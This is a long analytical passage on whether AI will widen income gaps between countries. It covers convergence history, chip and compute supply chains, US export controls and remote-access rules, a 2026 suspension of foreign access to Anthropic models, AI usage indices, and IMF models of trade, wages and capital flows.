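A standard growth model predicts that poor countries will grow faster than rich ones, because a farm's first tractor raises output more than its tenth. Economists call this *unconditional convergence* if it holds on average, whatever the countries' policies or schooling. It did not happen for most of the twentieth century. Lant Pritchett estimated that the ratio between the richest and poorest countries' incomes grew about fivefold from 1870 to 1990, as Marginal Revolution's *Convergence, Big Time* (2018) recounts.

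Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, found that this changed in the mid-1990s. They compared each country's income in a starting year with its growth from then until 2018 or 2019, for every starting year from 1960 to 2010 in three datasets. For starting years after 1995, poorer countries grew faster in all three, and the result was statistically significant. The ratio of American to Indian income rose from 17 in 1950 to nearly 30 in 1990, then fell to 9 by 2017. The shift toward convergence came mostly from faster growth in poor countries, though growth in rich countries also slowed by about half a percentage point.

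The catch-up is very slow and uneven. Patel and colleagues found that across 124 countries, the gap closed by about 0.4% a year between 2000 and 2019. At that rate, the average developing country would need some 170 years to close half of it. Middle-income countries grew fastest, and the catch-up rate was about 0.75 percentage points higher when they left out sub-Saharan Africa. They weight every country equally, so a small country counts as much as India.

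Manufacturing has converged much faster. Rodrik (2011), in *Unconditional Convergence*, found that labour productivity in individual manufacturing industries converged by 3.0 to 5.6% a year even where whole economies did not. At that rate, a gap would halve in roughly 12 to 23 years. Poor countries could catch up quickly in manufacturing, but most of their workers were in other sectors.

Later findings are mixed. Kremer, Willis and You's *Converging to Convergence* (2022) also found a move towards catch-up, beginning in the 1960s, and linked it to improving policies and institutions in poorer countries. But the World Bank's *The Great Reversal* (2024) reported that in half of the 75 poorest countries, income per head grew more slowly than in rich countries over 2020–24. The pandemic struck at the start of that period, so the slowdown may be temporary. Even so, convergence began two centuries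 after the first cotton mills and may not last.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI is spreading far faster than the machines of the industrial revolution did. In the United States, farm households got electricity more than 30 years after the cities. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that AI reached adoption rates in two years that took the internet about five. This speed would make AI look like an equalising technology if slow arrival were the only cause of uneven development.

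Intensity of use still differs widely between countries. In August 2025, Singapore used Anthropic's Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. India was nonetheless second only to the United States in total use, and over half of its use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. Quick arrival, light use and a narrow range of tasks are what Comin and Mestieri's pattern would look like at an early stage. The evidence covers one company's product at one moment, and intensity could still rise, but it weakens the argument that AI will equalize incomes because anyone with a phone can use it.

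Until well into the nineteenth century, Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting textile machinery, but people carried the designs abroad anyway. A trained model is a file, which costs far less to copy than a mill, and anyone who has it can run it on suitable hardware. But its owner can keep the file secret and sell only the use of it, which a maker of spinning machines could not easily do. So AI could be much easier to spread than industrial technology or much easier to withhold, depending on what its owners decide.

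The comparison is weakest on labour. Factories needed workers, which is part of why manufacturing could spread to countries with low wages. With AGI, a country might have access to the technology but lose the low-wage advantage that helped Japan, and later China, catch up. This has not happened in the last two centuries, so the 170-year figure could be too pessimistic or far too optimistic as a guide.

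Allen's argument about wages applies better to the years before AGI. The average white-collar worker earns about four and a half times as much in the United States as in India, according to the figures Murugan and colleagues use. If an AI system could do that worker's job for $3,000 a month, an American firm would save money by buying it and an Indian firm would not. The gap in incentives is larger than these figures suggest, because the wages are adjusted for local prices, while an Indian firm might have to pay a world price for AI. Early AI would therefore replace labour mainly in rich countries, as the spinning jenny did. If the price then fell to $300, firms in both countries would save money by buying it. Steam engines also became profitable in more countries as engineers made them burn less coal, but that took more than a century.

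AI relies on electricity and chips much as early industry relied on coal. Coal was expensive to move, so industry grew up near the mines or the ports, but a data centre can serve customers on another continent. A country without cheap power could therefore use AI heavily, while one with plenty of cheap power might host the data centres and gain little. UNDP warns of countries that house "data farms" for foreign AI and are left with the environmental damage. In Pomeranz's account, American plantations were in a similar position, growing the cotton while most of the industry that used it developed in Britain.

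The lesson for AI depends on how much force contributed to the Great Divergence. If British coal and wages explain most of it, the owners of frontier AI could pull far ahead without coercing anyone. If the main causes were conquest and imposed tariffs, a similar gap would require those owners to make the political choice to use their lead against others. Both explanations are consistent with what happened in India, where machines undercut the spinners and colonial rule removed the means of protecting them. Britain took control of Bengal before mechanised spinning made British cotton competitive, so it did not need an industrial lead to begin its empire in India, though that lead later made the empire more damaging to Indian manufacturers.

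## Where compute, chips and energy are, and who can use them from afar

Britain began its industrial revolution with coal, mills and engineers at home, and mainly had to import cotton. Frontier AI depends on a longer chain of suppliers that no country holds in full, although American companies own most of the finished compute. People use AI in far more places than companies run it, because a model in a data centre in Virginia can answer a question from Lagos within seconds. The adopter region in the four-region world relies on this remote access, and how secure that access is depends on who owns each step of the chain.

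### The chain from lithography to model

Making an AI chip starts with *lithography*, which uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and it does not ship them to China. It still sells some older machines there and expects China to provide about a fifth of its sales in 2026. A Chinese company announced its own machine for much coarser circuits in 2023 but has never deployed it, according to *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026), a commentary that collects figures from several research groups.

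Most AI chips are American designs made in Taiwan. According to Stanford HAI (2026), Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's AI chips with an older process. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that only 26% of the chips SMIC makes with this process work, compared with 90% at TSMC. At those rates, SMIC has to make about three and a half times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones.

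AI chips also need fast memory, which comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of figures from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei produces less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

Data centres house the chips, and builders describe a site's size by the electricity it can draw. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, could draw about 946 megawatts in September 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Developers expect a gigawatt site to take one to four years to build. New power plants and transmission lines often take longer, so many developers look for places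 with spare electricity or bring in their own gas turbines.

The last step, training a model, involves the fewest countries. The Business Standard opinion column *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* describes China as the only real competitor to the United States in frontier models and says that Mistral, the French company leading in Europe, has lost a lot of ground.

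The United States leads in chip design and AI models but relies on the Netherlands and Taiwan for the steps needed to make the chips. A war over Taiwan would therefore cut off the supply of new chips to the United States as well as everyone else, though installed chips would keep working. China would still suffer more. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

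### How the world's compute divides

Researchers count AI compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same processing power. Stanford HAI estimates that the world total is 17.1 million and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Each country's share depends on what is counted.

| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
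| Compute supplied from 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Compute supplied in the first half of 2026 | 78% | no figure |
| Forecast of ownership in 2031 | about 69% | about 15% |

The first row uses the dataset from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025). The dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI compute, because many companies don't publish details of their clusters. Pilz and colleagues found that Britain, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, had become marginal. Epoch AI based its newer count on customs records and production data, which also capture chips that nobody has publicly linked to a site. The yearly figures come from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's work. By these figures, the American share of new compute was 60 to 63% in 2022–24 and 72% in 2025. China received about 18% of the chips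 by number, but these were weaker.

The 2031 figures are from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which gives Europe about 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States about 11%. The American share is the remainder.

China's total compute is especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's compute. Trade records give this some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes the chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total. ChinaTalk is confident of the order of magnitude but would not be surprised if the figure were wrong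 by a wide margin.

A few American companies own most of this compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The estimate covers chips from five manufacturers and misses some owners.

Most countries have no AI data centre of any size. *The Global A.I. Divide* (New York Times, 2025) reports that Oxford researchers found nine large cloud companies together offering AI chips in just 32 countries at the end of 2024. American companies ran 87 of the computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. The count leaves out private and government sites, so the true number of countries is probably higher, but it would have to be several times higher to include most countries.

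### New sites in the Gulf, India and Africa

The Gulf states have the most ambitious plans outside the two leading countries. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, more than five times that of Colossus 2. The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. The war in Iran has since made the region look riskier. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the worldwide expansion of compute but could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

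Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend about $15 billion over five years on a gigawatt-scale AI site at Visakhapatnam, India. India would then host far more compute, though an American company would own the added capacity.

Africa is much further behind. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, announced a plan in 2025 to install about 12,000 Nvidia chips across five countries. Even if each matched an H100, they would provide 0.07% of the world's AI compute, while Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people. Electricity is a large part of the problem. Nigeria's grid usually delivers 4 to 5 gigawatts to more than 200 million people, so a data center like Colossus 2 would use about a fifth of that power.

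All these plans are announcements, and builders often finish late or build less than promised. Europe 2031 nonetheless forecasts that the rest of the world will overtake Europe, partly because companies are also planning sites of several hundred megawatts in Australia, Malaysia and Japan.

### American control of chips abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its policy towards other countries has changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted more than 100 countries into tiers with different export limits. The European Commission objected that dozens of countries would drop to "second-tier status", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, and chipmakers warned that buyers would turn to China. The Trump administration announced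 in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

US export policy towards China itself loosened for a while. From 15 January 2026, officials considered sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, though sellers had to certify, among other things, that there was enough supply in the United States (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Officials approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that chipmakers asked to sell to China between December 2025 and May 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). The disclosed records list the approved orders as not shipped, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping those chips. Beijing also contributed to China's shortage by choosing to discourage purchases, telling data centres that had received state money to use only Chinese chips.

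The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not import the best chips got around the controls by renting time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, and American officials were criticised for not acting on it. Megaspeed denies sending chips to China. A White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using Nvidia chips remotely through Thailand for its Kimi K3 model, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). China's government rejected the allegation.

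In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule on the remote use of chips. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s, a small fraction of a modern training cluster. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

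Exporters also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. To build a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, a Malaysian company therefore needs Washington's permission, while an American company only needs its supplier to file reports. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), adds that the United Arab Emirates needs licences except where only pre-approved companies take part, and that Israeli chip designers will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

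If a foreign data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, its operator must get US authorisation even for chips it already owns, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already stated in May 2026 that its licence requirement depended on a buyer's parent company, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in another country also needed a licence.

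It is hard to predict how well the rule will work, because exporters must find out who ultimately controls a data centre's customers, and smugglers and shell companies will try to hide this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the agency's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable. Still, the rule has already changed the position of countries such as Malaysia, which could once buy chips freely and rent them to anyone.

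### Who could use frontier models in 2026

A company can withdraw a hosted model from users abroad in minutes, while a government finds it hard to recall a chip from a foreign buyer. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company switched both models off for all customers because it could not comply selectively. Its older models stayed available.

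Anthropic believed officials were reacting to a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and disagreed that this justified withdrawing the model. No American government had taken such a sweeping step against foreign use of an American company's models before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the move "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the United States would not use this leverage.

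Two weeks later, officials let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions, as The Business Times reported in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to ‘trusted partners’* (2026). "Trusted" American firms benefited first, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The government then lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, which has more safeguards, but kept Mythos 5 limited to vetted partners. Ordinary customers abroad lost access for a few weeks, which probably did little damage, though it would have been much harder on a country that ran its hospitals on the model.

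Officials did this by letter and published no list of countries. The November chip rule removed an earlier licensing requirement for exporting model weights, which the government had never enforced. A foreign ministry therefore cannot look up whether it will keep its access.

The United States is not the only source of restrictions. Techzine's *US blocks Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* links European regulation to the late arrival or absence of some advanced AI in Europe, such as Google's Bard in 2023. Business Standard reports that China's Ministry of Commerce has met technology companies to discuss limiting exports of their best models. American developers also choose their customers. OpenAI, for example, offered its specialised cybersecurity models only to participants in a restricted programme.

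In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, but the software spread anyway because people could copy it. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) identifies two differences with AI. Developers keep their best models on their own servers, and a thief who copied one would usually need a data centre to run it. Open models, which anyone can download, are the main fallback for countries that lose access. How fast a lead fades depends a good deal on how far these models lag behind the best ones.

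### What a network connection can supply

Remote use is enough for most of what people do with AI today. A nurse can ask about a drug interaction, a pupil can get help with algebra, and a ministry can have a program written. Distance adds little delay, because light in optical fibre covers 10,000 kilometres in about 50 milliseconds. A round trip adds about a tenth of a second to an answer that takes several seconds to produce. Some benefits also remain after access ends, since a ministry can keep running a tax program that a model wrote.

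Remote users don't control the model, and its owner can retire a version that a hospital has built its procedures around. They also have no guarantee of access, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June 2026.

In a shortage, foreign users are likely to be served last. The requirement that chip sellers certify sufficient American supply before selling to China put domestic buyers first, though it applied to hardware and to a rival. A government that expected AI to decide an economic or military contest might give domestic users the same priority in running models, and friendly countries would then lose service when they needed it most.

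Money would also flow from the adopter region to the leader. If each of the adopter region's 3 billion people spent $20 a month on the leader's AI, the leader would receive $720 billion a year, or $1,440 for each of its residents. The adopter's governments could tax the sales, but taxing the profits would be much harder. They would also collect less income tax if the AI replaced office workers in the region.

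Finally, physical work such as repairing a bridge requires more than a connection to remote AI. The AI could plan a robot's work, but someone would have to build, ship and maintain the robot, and it would need electricity on site. A delay of a tenth of a second is also too long for catching a falling object, so a robot needs some computing power on board. In the bypassed region, where most people farm or do other physical work, these requirements may be a bigger limitation than the lack of control.

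Hosting a data centre fixes only some of these problems. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), distinguish three things a country might have at home: the data centre, the company that owns it, and the maker of its chips. India will have only the first at Google's site in Visakhapatnam. It gains construction work, some tax and a faster connection. It also gains some bargaining power, since a host government can seize the buildings or cut off their electricity. But a seizure would not necessarily yield a working model, and new chips would stop arriving.

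For everyday use in peacetime, the location of the chips matters little, and who owns the chips and the model matters more. Location becomes important mainly when the owner and the host country are in dispute. Poorer countries could get better prices and priority by sharing compute, but they would still depend on whoever supplies the chips.

### Who actually uses AI

Usage figures are a rough measure of how far remote access reaches. Appel and colleagues devised the Anthropic AI Usage Index, which divides a country's share of conversations with Claude by its share of the world's working-age population (ages 15 to 64). A country with 2% of those people and 1% of the conversations would score 0.5. Based on a million conversations in August 2025, Israel had the highest score, at 7, followed by Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. Scores generally rose with income.

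Microsoft's AI Economy Institute instead estimates the share of people who have used any generative AI product. It starts from anonymised data about Microsoft's own software and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. For the second half of 2025 it reported 16.3% worldwide, with 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries and 14.1% in poorer ones. The United Arab Emirates led with 64%. The United States ranked 24th, with 28.3%, despite having most of the world's compute.

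These rankings show that a country can use AI heavily without owning much of it, but they are poor measures of how much the country benefits. Both count use regardless of its value, so a homework answer counts as much as a better cancer treatment plan. Anthropic's index covers free and individual paid accounts on the company's own website, and has no country figures for businesses that connect Claude to their own systems, where some of the largest gains might be. Anthropic also does not offer Claude in China. Microsoft's adjustments are likely to be least reliable in poor countries, where many people go online only by phone and few own a Windows computer.

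Differences in how people use Claude are also hard to interpret. Appel and colleagues found that, even after accounting for the mix of tasks, people in low-scoring countries were more likely to hand a whole task to Claude, while people in high-scoring countries were more likely to work through tasks with it or use it to learn. Delegating might mean that workers are getting more done, or that they are learning less.

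### Whether energy or climate could make new centres

Many governments with cheap electricity or cold air hope to attract data centres, sometimes under special laws. Cheap power alone is a fairly weak attraction, because electricity is a small part of the cost. Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion, in line with what builders have quoted, and its equipment lasts five years on average. The site then costs $10 billion a year before electricity. Running it non-stop uses 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, which costs about $530 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. Halving the price of power would save about $260 million, less than 3% of the yearly cost. A cold climate that cut electricity use by a fifth would save about $105 million.

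Getting power quickly is worth much more, because a year's delay would leave billions of dollars of equipment idle. Speed is the better argument for energy-rich regions. Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028, and argues that energy will decide the contest between the United States and China. In 2025 China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States.

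China's position is the best evidence against this view, because China has the electricity but lacks the chips. Heffernan estimates that, at the end of 2026, all the AI chips Huawei has produced since 2025 would fill at most about a tenth of the country's data-centre capacity. Meanwhile, the American share of new compute has kept rising despite the strain on the American grid. Energy would matter more if good chips became plentiful, or if American companies ran so short of power that they moved their newest equipment abroad.

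The Gulf is the most likely place for that to happen, since it has gas, sunshine, capital and governments that can approve a site quickly. Its climate is among the worst for cooling, which suggests that cool air matters much less than power and money. The Emirates have also trained their own models, called Falcon, so they are trying to do more than host data centres for others. But they buy their best chips from American companies, and under the November rule those chips need either an American licence or a buyer already on the US government's approved list.

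## How trade, wages and investment would carry AI's effects abroad

A region that uses little AI still shares markets with regions that use a lot. Its exporters compete with automated factories, its savers can buy shares in foreign AI companies, and its shops sell imports that AI may have made cheaper. Economists study these links mostly with models, because there is little to measure so far.

### A model with two regions

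*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), presents one of the simplest models. An advanced region and a developing region have equal numbers of workers and make the same good from labour, ordinary capital such as buildings and vehicles, and "robots", which include AI, software and automated machinery of all kinds. The regions differ only in *total factor productivity*, the output a region gets from given inputs. The paper sets this so that output per head is 15 times higher in the advanced region, the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. Workers cannot migrate, and wages adjust until everyone has a job, so automation can lower pay but cannot cause unemployment.

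The results depend mostly on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily firms replace workers with robots when wages rise relative to robot costs. If wages are ten times as high in one region as in another, and robots cost the same in both, firms in the high-wage region use ten times as many robots per worker at an elasticity of 1 and a thousand times as many (10³) at an elasticity of 3.

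Alonso and colleagues then double the productivity of robots in both regions, so the poorer region gets the same technology at the same time, which is more favourable to it than most forecasts assume. In their model, income from robots initially makes up 4% of the advanced region's income. The table gives the long-run rise in output per head. The 39% is their published figure, and the others come from solving their equations with the same parameters.

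| Elasticity of substitution | Advanced region | Developing region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 39% | 0.15% |

At an elasticity of 3, the income ratio between the regions grows from 15 to about 21. The developing region gains almost nothing because it had hardly any robots to improve and its wages are so low that it still pays to hire people. The share of robots in production is the first of the paper's three channels of divergence. Wages in the advanced region rise by only about 12%, since much of the extra income goes to the owners of robots and other capital.

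The size of the elasticity is uncertain. Across 43 countries in 2010, a 1% higher manufacturing wage was associated with about 1.65% more industrial robots per worker, which Alonso and colleagues take as a rough sign that the elasticity is well above 1. But rich countries may have more robots for other reasons, such as large car industries. The same data give a reason for optimism, because middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5% in 2010 to almost 24% in 2016, mostly due to China. A model that holds the productivity gap fixed cannot show a country catching up by automating.

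### Savings that move to the richer region

The second channel is investment. If AI makes capital more profitable in the richer region, savers in the poorer one have a reason to send their money there.

Suppose the poorer region produces 100 a year with 350 of capital, and the richer one produces 1,500 with 5,250. In both, workers receive 65% of output and owners of capital 35%, so capital earns 10% a year before wear and tear. AI then lets the richer region produce 10% more from the same labour and capital, which raises the return there to 11%. Capital leaves the poorer region until the return is about 10.9% in both. By then 45 of capital has moved, which cuts the poorer region's stock by 13% and adds less than 1% to the richer region's.

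| Poorer region | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in use at home | 350 | 305 |
| Output | 100 | 95.3 |
| Wages | 65 | 61.9 |
| Income of capital owners, including from abroad | 35 | 38.3 |
| Total income | 100 | 100.2 |

The region's total income hardly changes, but its workers lose nearly 5% and its owners of capital gain about 9%. The example assumes that the world's capital is fixed and moves freely. In practice, capital would leave as owners invested elsewhere instead of replacing worn-out machines.

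The full model gives similar results over time. When robots become twice as productive over four years and the elasticity is 3, output in the developing region falls at first, and its capital stock stays below its starting level for a long time. Wages drop in both regions, but further and for longer in the developing one. Later, its people can consume more than they produce because they earn interest on what they lent abroad. A government could avoid the slump by stopping capital from leaving, but its people would then miss nearly all of the long-run gain in consumption.

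*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), another IMF study, finds instead that rich countries would borrow less from the rest of the world after an AI boom, even though they invest more. In its simulations, AI greatly raises productivity in rich countries' healthcare, education and other services that people rarely buy across borders. Those services become cheaper, rich countries' currencies weaken in real terms, and their exports rise by more than enough to pay for the extra investment. The model of Alonso and colleagues has only one good, so it cannot show this effect. The claim that AI will drain capital from poor countries is therefore less certain than the claim that rich countries will gain more from AI.

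### What happens to the price of exports

A country's *terms of trade* are the price of what it sells abroad relative to the price of what it buys abroad. If a country's exports are worth a fifth of its income and their price falls by 10% relative to the price of its imports, its people lose about 2% of their purchasing power even though they produce as much as before.

To study this third channel, Alonso and colleagues add a second good and divide workers into skilled and unskilled. About 30% of workers are skilled in the advanced region and 2% in the developing region, which ends up making only the good that needs less skill. Robots replace unskilled workers and make skilled ones more productive. As robots improve, unskilled wages fall, and so does the price of the good that needs less skill. Firms in the developing region then have less reason to invest, and some production of that good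 moves to the advanced region. If robots replace unskilled workers easily enough, output in the developing region falls permanently. The other two channels don't permanently reduce any region's output.

This result depends on robots replacing unskilled workers. Alonso and colleagues note that the effect would reverse if robots replaced skilled workers, because the good that poorer countries export would then become relatively more expensive. Their assumption looked natural in 2020, when automation mostly meant factory machinery, but chatbots and coding tools affect office work first. Georgieva (2024), in *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let’s Make Sure It Benefits Humanity*, estimates that about 60% of jobs are exposed to AI in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. If AI lowered the price of accounting and legal services while farm labour stayed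 scarce, a country that exports coffee and imports professional services would do well. General-purpose robots could later bring back the original problem by replacing unskilled workers.

Some poorer countries export office work themselves. Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* cites a World Trade Organization estimate that AI could shrink the worldwide pay gap between high- and low-skilled workers by 3 to 4%. It also warns that AI could either make call centres, transcription and translation more competitive or eliminate them, and these industries have been important sources of growth in developing countries. The Philippines could therefore lose from the same change that helped a coffee exporter.

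### The loss of cheap labour as an advantage

In the models so far, a lost export industry matters only for the income it provided. Many development economists think export industries also matter for what they teach, because several Asian countries grew rich by starting with simple manufactured exports and moving to harder ones as their firms and workers learned. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI threatens to reverse the gains that poorer countries have made from joining the world economy over the past half-century. They expect the new technologies to save labour and natural resources and to produce winner-takes-all markets, all of which would favour rich countries.

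Labour-saving machines can remove the advantage that low wages give a poor country. Suppose sewing a shirt takes half an hour, which costs $0.40 in a country where workers earn $0.80 an hour and $8 where they earn $16. Even if shipping and tariffs add $1, the buyer saves $6.60 by ordering from the low-wage country. Now suppose a machine that costs the same everywhere cuts the labour to two minutes. The saving on wages falls to about $0.50, less than the $1 for shipping and tariffs, so the factory moves closer to its customers. Even if wages in the poorer country fell to zero, the saving would be only about $0.53, so the factory would not return.

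Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out learning on the job, so it probably understates what a country loses when a factory closes or never opens. They add that Africa will account for more than half of the growth in the world's labour force to 2030. Governments there had hoped that factories leaving China as it grew richer would employ many of these new workers.

The export route is still open. Cloth is hard for machines to handle because it is soft, so people still sew most of the world's clothes. AI could also open another route, since good translation and coding tools might let workers sell services to foreign customers who would not have hired them before. Alonso and colleagues mention this possibility but do not model it. An AI that could do the whole job itself would close that route too.

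### Estimates by country group

Cerutti and colleagues estimated how much AI would raise output over ten years in eight groups of countries. They started from simulations for the United Kingdom, in which AI raises productivity by 1.3 to 3.4% over ten years, and scaled this gain for other countries by *exposure*, the share of jobs that involve tasks AI can affect, and *preparedness*, an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. They multiplied the two, so a country with half the exposure and half the preparedness of the United States gets a quarter of the US productivity gain. They then put the gains into a model of world trade and investment.

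| Rise in output after ten years | Small AI gains | Large AI gains |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world, mostly low-income | 0.7% | 2.2% |

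Every group gains, and the gap widens only slightly. Even with large AI gains, American income would go from 15 times that of a poorer country to about 15.4 times. At the slow average rate of catch-up since 2000, the poorer country would close the added gap in two to three years.

Cerutti and colleagues also modelled a case where export controls and shortages halve the productivity gain in poorer countries other than China. Output there rises by about one percentage point less, and the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. Raising each poorer country's preparedness to the level of the best in its group only partly closes the gap. The model has no unemployment. It also has no foreign ownership of companies, so it cannot capture AI firms sending home the profits of their foreign subsidiaries.

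Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise productivity. Cerutti and colleagues report that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity in the United States by only about 0.7% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, using the same framework, get a median of 6.8%. Much of the difference comes from the share of tasks that firms would find it profitable to hand over to AI. Acemoglu puts it at 4.6%, while Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply about 30%. If Acemoglu is right, AI would barely change the gap between countries in the next decade. But his estimate concerns AI of roughly the kind available when he wrote, so it is a poor guide to AI that could do most jobs.

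Industry-level evidence supports the direction of the IMF estimates. In *Artificial Intelligence and Growth in Advanced and Emerging Economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026) studied 56 economies and 16 industries and concluded that generative AI would probably help advanced economies more in the short run. Emerging economies have fewer industries built on knowledge work and are less prepared to adopt AI.

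UNDP is more optimistic about growth and more worried about inequality. It estimates that AI could add around 2 percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, and nearly $1 trillion over a decade to the output of ASEAN, a bloc of Southeast Asian countries. The growth figure looks high, because two extra points a year would make an economy about 22% larger after ten years, while Cerutti and colleagues expect a gain of 3 to 3.5% in China and emerging Asia in their more favourable case. Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for the region, warned of "huge uncertainty" about such estimates when presenting *The Next Great Divergence*.

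UNDP expects two gaps to appear in each of three channels, which are people, the economy and government. One is a *capability gap*, because richer countries are better placed to use AI, and the other is a *vulnerability gap*, because poorer countries have less protection when it does harm. For example, the Philippines or Vietnam may lack the money that a rich country can spend on retraining clerks who lose their jobs. A rich government can use AI to improve its services, while a poor one may come to depend on a foreign system that it cannot audit. Productivity gains also differ by sector, at 3 to 5% in finance but less than 1% in agriculture, which employs a larger share of workers in poorer countries.

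Most of UNDP's evidence shows how unequal countries are at the start. In some rich economies two in three people use AI tools, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries. In Asia and the Pacific, only one in four city dwellers and fewer than one in five people in the countryside can do basic work in a spreadsheet. These figures make divergence plausible, but they don't measure AI's effect on the gap between countries.

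### What poorer regions could gain

The best counterargument is that AI makes expert advice cheap, and poor countries have the fewest experts. A doctor's opinion that costs $100 in Boston may be unavailable at any price in rural Malawi. UNDP's examples include software that screens for disease without a specialist, apps that identify crop pests, and tutoring in a pupil's own language. Output figures would miss much of the benefit, since a child who survives malaria adds almost nothing to GDP that year. But a clinic still needs drugs and electricity to act on the advice.

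Countries can also skip stages of development. Cerutti and colleagues cite M-Pesa, the Kenyan service that let people send and save money by phone without a bank branch nearby, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which built an advanced model at far lower cost than its rivals. Few rural Kenyans had a bank, so M-Pesa had little to displace and spread quickly.

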